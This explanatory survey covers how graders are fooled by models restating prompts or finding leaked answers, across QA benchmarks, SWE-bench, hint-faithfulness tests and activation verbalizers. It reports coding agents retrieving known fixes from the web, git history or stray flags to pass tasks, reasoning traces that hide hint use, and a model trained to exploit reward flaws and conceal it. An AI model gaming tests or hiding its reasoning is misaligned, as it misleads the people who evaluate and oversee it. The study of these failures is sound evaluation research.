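Language models restate questions in their answers, and a grader that searches for a reference string can give them credit for the repeated words. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical answer. Asked who won the American college basketball championship in 1989, a model replied, "The Michigan Wolverines won the NCAA basketball championship in 1989." The reference is "Michigan", so a substring grader correctly passes this answer, although most of it repeats the question.

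Suppose the question had been whether Michigan or Seton Hall, the losing finalist, won the title. The grader would pass the wrong answer "Seton Hall beat Michigan" because it contains the reference, and it would pass "either Michigan or Seton Hall" for the same reason. A model that always named both teams would score 100% on such questions, while one that picked a team at random would score about 50%.

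Requiring an exact match on a short final answer would help here. A length limit like the one Alves and Vermeersch use would not, because both bad answers are only a few words long. An evaluator can find the questions that need exact matching by submitting each question as its own answer, as an echo baseline, and counting how many pass.

### Overlap scores and lenient matching

Grading by word overlap has a similar weakness. For TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Fan and colleagues use ROUGE-1 to compare each answer with a set of correct references and a set of incorrect ones. ROUGE-1 works like ROUGE-L but counts shared words in any order. An answer passes if its best score against the correct references is higher than its best score against the incorrect ones.

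In an invented example, the question is "What happens if you swallow chewing gum?", the correct reference is "Nothing much happens if you swallow chewing gum", and the incorrect one is "Chewing gum stays in your stomach for seven years". A model that only repeats the question scores 0.80 against the correct reference and 0.25 against the incorrect one, so it passes without answering. Comparing against incorrect references corrects for this only if they repeat as much of the question as the correct ones do.

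Fan and colleagues also measured how much one lenient rule can affect scores. On three other sets of factual questions, their grader accepted an answer if it contained a reference answer or if a reference answer contained it. Under the second rule, "1975" would be accepted when the reference was "14 May 1975", but so would "14". They removed that rule and re-scored a small Llama model's answers to all 35,821 questions. The table compares the original model with versions trained by two methods, FSPO and their own CorVer.

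| Version | Answers that passed only under the second rule | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 457 | 37.68% | 36.20% | −1.48 |
| FSPO | 432 | 40.60% | 39.36% | −1.24 |
| CorVer | 132 | 45.98% | 45.67% | −0.31 |

These changes measure the grader's leniency rather than prompt echo, because the rule accepted answers that were shorter than the reference, wherever the words came from. But they show that a small detail of the grader can favour one system over another. CorVer's lead over FSPO grew from 5.38 to 6.31 points, possibly because CorVer's answers were longer and so fewer of them fitted inside a reference.

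Removing the rule doesn't necessarily make the scores more accurate, because some of the shorter answers were probably right. On a sample of 300 questions, a language model judge accepted slightly more answers from all three versions than the original grader did.

### Filling in a missing option or name

Some researchers test for contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions in a model's training data, by hiding part of an item and asking the model to fill it in with a short answer. The test works only if the visible part doesn't reveal the answer.

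In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng and colleagues (2023) hid one wrong option in each multiple-choice question and asked models to fill it in. A model might know the right answer from general knowledge but has much less reason to know which wrong answers the examiners chose. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, ChatGPT supplied the exact missing option 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%.

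Deng and colleagues removed questions whose options were too similar to each other, because a model could infer the missing option from the rest. A filter based on shared words can't catch every such case. The options "north", "south" and "east" have no words in common, but anyone can guess that the fourth is "west". Without a matched control of newly written questions, it is hard to tell how much of the 57% came from such guesses.

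*Speak, Memory* (Chang et al., 2023) used a test called name cloze to study which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 know. The researchers took short passages from novels that contained one character's name and no other names, hid the name and asked the model for it. The prompt therefore contained neither the answer nor the names of the character's companions, which would be strong clues. GPT-4 got 98% right for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Always guessing the most common name would have been right less than 1% of the time across all the books.

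Answers this short need careful interpretation, because in later Wikipedia tests by Cooper and colleagues, the model guessed single-token endings almost as often for unseen passages as for training ones. A hidden name is much harder to guess than an average next token, so the false-positive rate for name cloze should be far lower. Getting 98 out of 100 names right is strong evidence that the model knows the book, though a single correct name is weak evidence. Even the high score isn't evidence that the model memorized those passages word for word, because anyone who knows the story can guess Alice from a mention of a caterpillar with a water pipe.

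### Bug reports that contain the fix

Many coding benchmarks run the model's code instead of comparing it with a reference text. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent, which is a language model that can run commands and edit files, receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix. The agent's patch passes if the tests for that fix succeed and the project's other tests used in the evaluation still pass.

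Some bug reports already contain the solution. In one, a user reports that Django, a framework for building websites, wrongly drops some sorting instructions that run over several lines, and suggests two lines of code as a quick fix. An agent that copies such a fix has repaired the bug, so the grader is right to pass the patch. But the pass doesn't show that the agent could have worked out the fix itself.

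*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, 2025) estimated how often this happens. Three developers examined 251 successful patches by SWE-agent, which used GPT-4 and led the open-source entries on SWE-bench at the time. For 57 patches, the issue or the comments below it stated the solution, and for another 27 they gave a strong hint. Together these are 33% of the patches.

Another 62 patches (25%) passed because of weak tests. According to the developers, these patches were wrong, incomplete or in a different part of the code from the official fix. This is a separate problem from leaked solutions, because here the grader passes code that doesn't fix the bug.

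Aleithan reports that the agent's score falls from 12.47% to 4.58% when the leaks and weak-test cases are removed. The first version of the study, from 2024, put the final score at 3.97% because it counted 78 weak-test cases instead of 62, and 82 leaks instead of 84. The counts in the thesis can be used to work out how much of the drop comes from each group.

| Patches counted as successes | Number | Score | Change in points |
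|---|---|---|---|
| All patches marked as solved | 286 | 12.47% | |
| Only those whose logs confirm that every test passed | 251 | 10.94% | −1.53 |
| Also excluding leaked solutions and hints | 167 | 7.28% | −3.66 |
| Also excluding weak-test cases | 105 | 4.58% | −2.70 |

Leaked solutions therefore account for less than half of the drop. The first 1.53 points have nothing to do with either problem.

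Both counts may also be too high. Aleithan assumes that the agent could read the comments below each issue. SWE-bench's rules forbid leaderboard entries from using those comments, so a solution that appeared only in a comment would not have been in the prompt. Among the weak-test cases, one patch printed as an example of an incorrect fix looks correct. It reverses the keys of a Python dictionary, while the official fix reverses the dictionary itself, and both produce the same sequence.

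*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) measures the effect of weak tests with less human judgement. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the official fix changed. Running all the developers' available tests lowered the reported scores of several tools by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points, with no change to the issue text.

### Removing the solution from the issue

Discarding every success with a leaked solution assumes that the agent would have failed without the leak. Aleithan tested this on AutoCodeRover, another agent, which used GPT-4o. Of the 94 issues it had solved, 64 contained a solution or a hint. After Aleithan deleted the leaked text, the agent still solved 39 of the 64, or 61%. (The thesis also gives subtotals by type of leak, which add up to 37.)

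So most of these successes didn't depend on the leak. If the same share held for SWE-agent, leaks would have raised its score by about 1.4 points, not 3.7. This estimate is rough because the two agents differ and AutoCodeRover may have remembered some fixes from its training.

The experiment also lacked a control. Agents don't solve the same issues every time, and this agent had already solved all 64, so it would probably have failed some on a second attempt even with the text unchanged. Aleithan also deleted descriptions of the expected behaviour, which may have left the agent unsure what to build. Both problems would make the leaks seem more important than they were.

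### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests, but they did not screen for leaked solutions. Aleithan examined SWE-agent's 112 successes on the subset and found leaks in 43 (38%), a slightly larger share than in the full benchmark. Choosing clear descriptions may have favoured leaks, since spelling out the fix makes a report clearer.

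OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. These flaws make scores too low, the opposite effect of leaks and weak tests.

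The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to find out whether they remembered the official fix. GPT-5 had been given the fix and could have revealed it in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks.

The published examples differ in how much the prompt revealed. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and a request to recite the task, and it reproduced the fix's new pattern for checking usernames, which nothing in the prompt could have supplied. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query the database "when username is None", and its answer included the exact new condition, `if username is None or password is None`. The hint supplied the first half of that condition, so the second half is better evidence of memory, as are the file and function names GPT-5.2 gave.

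Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines from Astropy, an astronomy software library, almost exactly. The fix was to delete those lines, and the prompt had already explained that this change stopped an automatic conversion. The quotation is good evidence that the model had memorized Astropy's old code, which was public before the fix existed, but much weaker evidence that it had memorized the fix.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but soon found problems there too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The withdrawal came on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

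### Solutions left in the test environment

An agent can also find the answer after it starts work. Once it opens a file or web page that contains the fix, the fix is in its context, and the agent can copy it as easily as it could from the issue.

CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards institute NIST, calls this solution contamination. In late 2025 it described several cases from its own tests. It had used a language model to search the logs for them, and people checked the results. One benchmark, Cybench, asks agents to break into a computer system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. CAISI had accidentally left a flag in a configuration file, and agents found it. Other agents found flags in solutions posted online. GPT-5 succeeded this way three times and o3 once, across 40 tasks.

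All 14 models in CAISI's comparison also tried, on at least one task, to guess the flag by combining words and clues from the task description, but no guess succeeded. A substring grader is fairly safe from prompt echo when the target is an arbitrary string that the prompt doesn't contain, rather than something like the name of a basketball team.

On SWE-bench Verified, the project's own records can contain the answer. The program Git records every change to a project, and in some test environments that history included changes made after the bug was reported. CAISI found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed some of these later changes, but never the official fix for its task. o3 solved two of 498 tasks by looking up a newer version of the code online. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases, but the ones it found could hardly have affected the scores.

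Newer agents look up solutions far more often. Jain studied this for Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. A language model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web and sometimes from the git history.

Jain then deleted the history and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages.

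| Model | Score with open access | Score with restricted access | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | −14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | −20.7 |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Opus 4.8's score fell to 73.0% under the restrictions. It would have fallen to about 32% if the model had failed every task for which it had looked up the fix, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. As in Aleithan's experiment, discarding every success that involved a leak would have greatly understated the model's ability. The restricted score may still be too high, because the model could remember fixes from its training. The exception for software packages may also let the model find fixes, since CAISI found o3 installing the latest version of a library to read the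 corrected code.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a separate repair of the same benchmark that had a similar effect. The researchers blocked code-sharing sites, hid leftover test files and revised 102 tasks. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures. Another 15 failures became passes, a reminder that some results would change between runs even if nothing had leaked.

The effect is smaller on some benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, audits the largest one on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The model passed 500 of 712 attempts, and a language model judge flagged 24 of those passes as cheating. In five of them, the model had copied the fix from the original project's public code. In another five it had used answers visible in the task's files, and in four it had downloaded the benchmark's own solutions. Counting all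 24 as failures would lower the score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

In at least one of these cases, the model would probably have failed without the leak. Its task was to recover data from a database's encrypted log, but opening the database deleted the log. The model then searched GitHub, where it found the task's official solution.

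## Reasoning traces and activation descriptions that restate the input

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read these reasoning traces for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the traces mention what influenced the answer. In a hint test, researchers check this by deliberately putting an answer in the prompt, which happened by accident in the coding benchmarks, and seeing whether the model reports using it.

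Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. A grader decides whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint.

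*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, describes a well-known test of whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Young reports in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, acknowledged hints only 39% of the time. If that figure is right, someone who read R1's traces would usually not learn that a hint had changed the answer.

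### Repeating a hint and admitting to using it

Suppose a researcher asks a model which of four metals melts at the lowest temperature: tin (A), lead (B), zinc (C) or aluminium (D). The model correctly picks tin. The researcher then adds "A chemistry professor thinks the answer is C", and the model switches to zinc. The table shows how a grader that searches for the word "professor" would mark four invented traces.

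| Reasoning trace | Keyword grader | Admits relying on the hint |
|---|---|---|
| "The professor thinks it's C. Zinc's atoms bond weakly, so it melts first." | Acknowledged | No |
| "I would pick tin, but a chemistry professor should know, so C." | Acknowledged | Yes |
| "I would pick tin, but an expert disagrees with me, so C." | Not acknowledged | Yes |
| "Zinc's atoms bond weakly, so it melts first." | Not acknowledged | No |

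The first trace is prompt echo. It repeats the hint and then gives a separate reason for choosing zinc, even though the model chose tin without the hint. The hint alone would also pass if it were submitted as a trace.

Question demoting ignores words in a student's answer that also appear in the question. Ignoring the hint's words in the same way would not work here, because an honest admission also has to mention the professor. The second trace is an admission because it links the professor's opinion to the choice of C, and a keyword search can't detect that link.

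The first trace may still help someone monitoring the model, since any mention of the professor could make them suspicious. But it isn't evidence that the model reports its reasons honestly.

### Three graders for the same traces

Young measured how much the choice of grader matters, using 498 questions, 12 open-weight models and five kinds of hint that Chen and colleagues had also used. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and three graders marked every trace.

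The first grader searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces. The second sent the traces without a match to three language models and took a majority vote, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and put the rate at 69.7%.

The pipeline can't correct for echo, because it never re-examines a trace that the keyword grader has accepted. Its language models can only add acknowledgements. The table compares the pipeline with Claude for each kind of hint.

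| Source of the hinted answer | Cases | Pipeline | Claude | Pipeline's acknowledgements that Claude rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 45% |
| The model's own earlier answer (consistency) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 60% |
| Data attached to the question (metadata) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 16% |
| Grading code (grader) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 14% |
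| Improperly obtained information (unethical) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 15% |

(The table leaves out the keyword grader because Young's figures for it conflict. They average 74.4% across models but about 82% across kinds of hint.)

Among traces with sycophancy hints, Claude rejected 883 that the pipeline had accepted and accepted only two that the pipeline had rejected. In a typical case, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, then describes a "careful analysis" that also arrives at B. The two graders agreed on 56.5% of the sycophancy cases, compared with about 54% expected by chance given how often each accepted a trace.

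Across all five kinds of hint, Claude rejected 2,046 of the pipeline's 8,485 acknowledgements, or 24%. This is a rough estimate of how much of the pipeline's score came from repeating the prompt, because Claude makes mistakes too. For example, it generously accepted one trace because the phrase "expected format" seemed to refer to the metadata hint. No people labelled the traces, so neither grader's error rate is known.

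The choice of grader also changes which model looks most honest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh under Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8% respectively, both far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues found, though their study also used different prompts and a different version of the model. Young doesn't treat any of the graders as correct and recommends reporting a range.

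A useful control would be traces in which the model kept its original answer despite the hint. "The professor suggested C, but tin melts first" isn't an admission of relying on the hint, but a search for "professor suggested" would count it as one. The share of these traces that each grader accepted would estimate its false-positive rate. Young's comparison can't provide this estimate because it includes only cases in which the model followed the hint.

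### Other tests of written reasoning

Young's traces came from a larger companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026). *Lie to Me* describes earlier research in which three reasoning models acknowledged hints much more often than non-reasoning models did. That research used only sycophancy hints, the type on which Young's graders disagreed most, so the size of the difference may depend heavily on the grader.

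*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares a model's reasoning with the answer it gives the user. Young argues that such comparisons could be more robust because nobody has to judge whether a mention of the hint affected the decision. But if a grader searches both texts for keywords, a trace that only repeats the hint will still look more open about it than the answer does.

Removing the hint avoids the problem because the model has no hint to repeat. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a researcher might ask whether the Danube is longer than the Loire, and separately whether the Loire is longer than the Danube. If a model answers yes both times, with a plausible argument for each, at least one of the arguments must be unsound. However, the contradiction doesn't show what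 influenced the answers.

None of these methods can determine from the text alone what happened inside the model. To find out, researchers look at its activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says this has become more urgent for Anthropic's interpretability team because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so traces reveal less. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but in December 2026 the team did not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

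### Answering without the activations

Tools that describe activations usually involve two language models. The *target* is the model under study, and the *verbalizer* receives the target's activations and describes them or answers questions about them. Activations contain a lot of information about the input, so a verbalizer can answer correctly without revealing anything about the target beyond the text it was processing.

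*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared verbalizers with an input-only baseline, in which the verbalizer's underlying model received the input text and the question but no activations. If the baseline did as well as the verbalizer, the test didn't require access to the target model's internal state.

Li and colleagues tested two methods on questions from earlier studies of verbalizers. *Patchscopes* inserts a single activation into an untrained model, while *LIT* trains the verbalizer to answer questions and gives it the activations for the whole input. For example, the input might mention the United States, and the question might ask for the country's currency. An answer passed if "dollar" appeared anywhere in its first 20 tokens. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of question.

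| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline on average. The word "dollar" isn't in the input, so the verbalizer can't have copied it, but any model that has learned about currencies can infer it from the country's name. The result shows that these questions can't be used to distinguish a description of the target's knowledge from a restatement of its input. It doesn't show that the verbalizers ignored the activations, since they had no other way to identify the country.

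Li and colleagues also tested whether a verbalizer could answer questions by first reconstructing the input. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to turn activations back into the original text. An ordinary Llama model given only the reconstructed text averaged 0.64 on the same questions, compared with 0.61 for LIT using activations from the same layer. Reconstruction would therefore be enough to produce LIT's scores, but this result doesn't show that LIT works that way.

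### Facts the verbalizer has never processed

A better test uses facts that the target contains but the input and the verbalizer do not. Li and colleagues wrote biographies of imaginary people and trained the target on them. They then named one of these people in the input and asked the verbalizer for one of six facts, such as the person's country or favourite food.

In the first of three versions, the facts fit the cultural background that each person's name suggests. The second version shuffles the facts among the people, and the third uses fantasy names and invented facts. The table gives average accuracy over the six facts.

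| Version | Input text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy names and facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT identified the right country 72% of the time when the facts fit the names, but only 3% of the time after the facts were shuffled. The target had learned the shuffled facts too, so most of LIT's correct answers must have come from the names rather than from the target's knowledge.

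Patchscopes did somewhat better on the shuffled facts, mainly for sports and board games. It produces one output for each layer of the verbalizer and gets credit if any of them is right, which helps when there are only a few likely answers.

The zeros for fantasy facts are harder to interpret. The target had learned these facts, but the verbalizers received activations from the first 15 layers, where the facts may not have been present. If so, even a perfect verbalizer would have failed.

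Reversing the roles gives clearer evidence. When Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer but not the target on the fantasy facts, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.45 for LIT and from 0.24 to 0.50 for Patchscopes, depending on the fact. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The rest must have come from the verbalizer's own knowledge, because the target had not been trained on the facts.

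### Secret words and unwritten reasoning

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on a wider range of tasks and got better results on information absent from the prompt. One test used 20 target models that other researchers had trained to help a user guess a secret word without stating it. Neither the prompt nor the target's training data contained the word, and the verbalizer had never received activations from these models before the test. The verbalizer named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals.

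Another of their tests is weaker evidence because an input-only baseline could decode the secret, which was an instruction hidden in the prompt in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. The verbalizer found the instruction 59% of the time, and the best earlier internal method found it 52% of the time.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call the reconstruction shortcut "text inversion" and tried to train verbalizers on questions that avoid it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a reasoning trace in two and write a question about the second part, which the verbalizer had to answer using only the activations from the first. They told Claude to choose questions that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the older training data with these questions raised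 the verbalizer's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Other changes raised it to 0.435.

In one test, Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and compared answers based on its activations with answers based on the text. Karvonen and colleagues' original verbalizer scored 2.10 out of 5 with the activations for the last 50 tokens, more than a model that read the full text. It scored 1.26 with only the final token's activations. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that in many other cases people could reach the same insight by reading the trace.

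Checking whether repeated samples agree can filter out invented answers. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping an answer only when at least eight of ten samples agreed on it raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left an answer for just 19.4% of the cases.

### Descriptions trained to rebuild activations

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* don't need questions at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a verbalizer to describe an activation and a second model to rebuild the activation from the description. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

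FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (variance of the original activations)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the rebuilt activations are no better than always using the average.

A description can earn much of this score by restating the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of the input text, which gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) objects that reconstruction may reward a rough gist of the activation without checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims in the descriptions. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

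The activation descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word. Their 500-token limit keeps them from quoting longer inputs in full, but they could still restate those inputs by summarizing them. The team uses five tests of how informative the descriptions are, and concedes that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of them. It therefore uses the tests only to compare versions of the tool.

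In separate experiments, the researchers looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented its situation as a test without writing this in its response. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description indicated awareness of a test. Their grader had to ignore descriptions that only identified the task's format or subject, such as "Indian chemistry exam format". It counted "a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness because GPQA is a science benchmark. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

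The grader flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, no response mentioned a test. The grader also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions probably reflected that subject.

The team then checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use, and it tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. But both comparisons change the text, so a model that read only the text might show the same pattern. In a stronger check, they kept the prompts the same and changed the activations directly, adding or subtracting a pattern associated with being in a test. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the pattern raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it. Restating the prompt would not explain this, although the change could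 also have affected the responses the descriptions came from.

In an audit, the same tool helped reveal a hidden objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had learned from invented documents about flaws in the programs that score models during training. Further training taught it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. For general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?", some of the tool's descriptions named a fictitious Oxford study from those documents.

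None of this was in the prompts, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it had the same knowledge in its own weights. Li and colleagues' experiments show that a verbalizer can draw on such knowledge. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to discover the objective, but it means the tool may not have read the objective from the activations.

### The same text in different models

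*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment that controls for both the input and what the verbalizer had learned in training. The researchers took three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. They ran the same text through all three and applied a verbalizer trained only on the original model. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each copy. Because the text and the verbalizer were the same each time, the differences must have come from the activations.

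Another approach is to give the verbalizer only the difference between two models' activations on the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues did this with an original model and a fine-tuned copy. One such copy had learned to give risky financial advice, and the verbalizer identified this even though the prompt had nothing to do with money. Subtraction works somewhat like trimming because it removes much of what the prompt contributes to both sets of activations.

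*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning changes an activation in the first place:

activation shift = (mean squared difference between the two models' activations) / (variance across neutral prompts in the original model)

A shift of 0 means fine-tuning left the activation unchanged, and a shift of 1 means it moved the activation about as far as the activations for neutral prompts typically differ from one another. If the shift were only 0.05, a description of the prompt alone could rebuild the fine-tuned model's activation almost as well as the original model's. A high FVE would then be little evidence that the description captured what the model learned in fine-tuning.

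## Choosing a correction and validating the grader

Suppose a letting agency has trained a chatbot on its private inspection reports and wants to know how often the chatbot recites them. An evaluator picks one sentence of 16 to 20 words from each of 1,000 reports as the target. The evaluator then gives the chatbot the covering note that came with each report and asks it to write a letter to the property's owner. The grader reports a leak if the letter and the target share at least eight words in a row.

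One target is "The tenant keeps eleven ferrets in the airing cupboard and has asked us not to tell the owner." If the covering note also mentions the tenant's eleven ferrets in the airing cupboard, the chatbot can trigger the grader by repeating the note.

The grader flags 100 of the 1,000 letters. A real evaluator would not know what produced each match, but this test is invented, so we can specify the causes. In 43 letters, the chatbot recited the target from memory. In the other 57, it copied the note, reassembled the note's words, or guessed a routine sentence, such as one about the boiler's yearly service. The grader also missed two real leaks because the chatbot had changed every few words. The true leak rate is therefore 45 in 1,000, or 4.5%, less than half the grader's 10%.

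### Five corrections on the same letters

The table shows how many of the flagged letters remain after four of the corrections. The fifth, a matched control, doesn't remove any letters. A note "reveals much" here if it contains at least 40% of the target's words.

| What produced the match | No correction | Trimming | Cue-overlap limit | Overlap penalty | Input-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
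| Copied from the note | 30 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Reassembled from the note's words | 15 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Routine sentence, guessed | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Memory, note reveals little | 28 | 28 | 28 | 22 | 27 |
| Memory, note reveals much | 15 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| All flagged letters | 100 | 61 | 44 | 48 | 47 |

Trimming removes from each match any run of five or more words that also occurs in the note, and keeps the flag only if eight words in a row remain. It catches all 30 copies but none of the reassembled or routine sentences, and it also discards nine real leaks. Suppose the note contains the first twelve words of the sentence about the ferrets, and the chatbot recites all eighteen. Trimming leaves only the six words that contain the secret, "us not to tell the owner", so it drops the flag.

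*Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) shows how much overlap can survive trimming in a real test. Two model roles worked on the same problem, while a mask kept one from reading the other's private reasoning. A count of shared 4-grams still put leakage at 84%, largely because both roles used the same formulas, terms and answer options. After the researchers subtracted 4-grams that appeared in the prompt and earlier public messages, the score was 54% with the mask and 64% without it. The ten-point gap may reflect real leakage, but most of the 64% does not.

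A cue-overlap limit works on the same principle as cue-resistant memorization. The evaluator leaves out every target for which the note supplies at least 40% of the words, in any order, which removes 300 of the 1,000 targets. Eight words are 40% of a 20-word sentence, so the limit removes every copied match. Four reassembled sentences remain because the chatbot added enough words of its own, and all the routine sentences remain too. The limit also removes all 15 leaks in which the note revealed much. The 44 flags among the remaining 700 targets therefore give a rate of 6.3% that applies only to reports the notes barely describe.

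An evaluator can use clean prompts to choose the overlap limit. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes prompts for particular tasks and sometimes puts the reference answer in them. The researchers set the limit at the 99th percentile of overlap for clean prompts, so it should wrongly reject about 1% of those. The limit missed prompts that contained only a short conclusion, such as "The final answer is 42", so they had to add a separate rule for such phrases.

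An overlap penalty is less drastic. Suppose each matching word is worth one point, or half a point if the note also contains it, and the grader requires eight points. A nine-word copy scores 4.5 and fails. But five of the notes contain the entire target, and copies of it pass because an 18-word copy scores 9. The full recitation of the sentence about the ferrets, which trimming discarded, passes with about 11 points. The penalty affects short leaks most, because an eight-word leak fails if the note contains even one of its words, including a common word like "the".

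The penalty leaves 48 flagged letters, close to the true total of 45, but only because its errors happen to nearly cancel out. Fifteen of the 48 are false alarms, and 12 real leaks are missing. An evaluator who checked only the total would think the penalty worked almost perfectly.

For the input-only baseline, the evaluator gives the same notes to the model from before the agency trained it on the reports. If that earlier model also matches the target, the flag doesn't count. This catches most false matches of every kind, including routine sentences, but it misses some because the two models may copy different parts of the same note. It also discards eight real leaks because the earlier model could produce them from the note too. The two models should write in a similar style, since the plot-summary study suggests that a change of style alone can alter the number of matches.

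*ReplicationBench* (2025), which asks agents to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, includes a baseline of this kind. The researchers prevented the agents from running code but required a best guess for every task. The agents guessed right less than 9% of the time. When the researchers stopped masking the results in the papers, some agents scored at least 15 to 20% higher by copying the values.

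For the matched control, the evaluator repeats the whole procedure with 1,000 reports written after the chatbot was trained, and the grader flags 60 of them. These reports have the same kinds of notes and routine sentences, so the 60 include all three kinds of false alarm. The evaluator can conclude that roughly 60 of the original 100 flags are probably false, but can't tell which ones. The control discards no real leaks unless the evaluator also uses it to set a threshold, as in the conformal test, because a threshold can exclude short leaks. The control would fail if the agency's staff had started writing shorter notes, because it would then contain less echo than the test.

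The matched control is the best choice for measuring an overall leak rate. If the agency wants a list of reports to delete from the training data, it needs to inspect individual letters, and trimming would leave 61 to read instead of 100. But a developer who wants to show that a chatbot is safe should be wary of relying on any of the four corrections in the table, because each discards at least eight real leaks.

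An evaluator who writes the prompts can also keep the target's words out of them. Feng and Stiller (2026) note in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* that a judge that reads only the output needs this restriction to rule out prompt echo. The agency could rewrite its notes this way, but the test would then no longer show what happens with the notes its staff actually use.

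### Testing the grader

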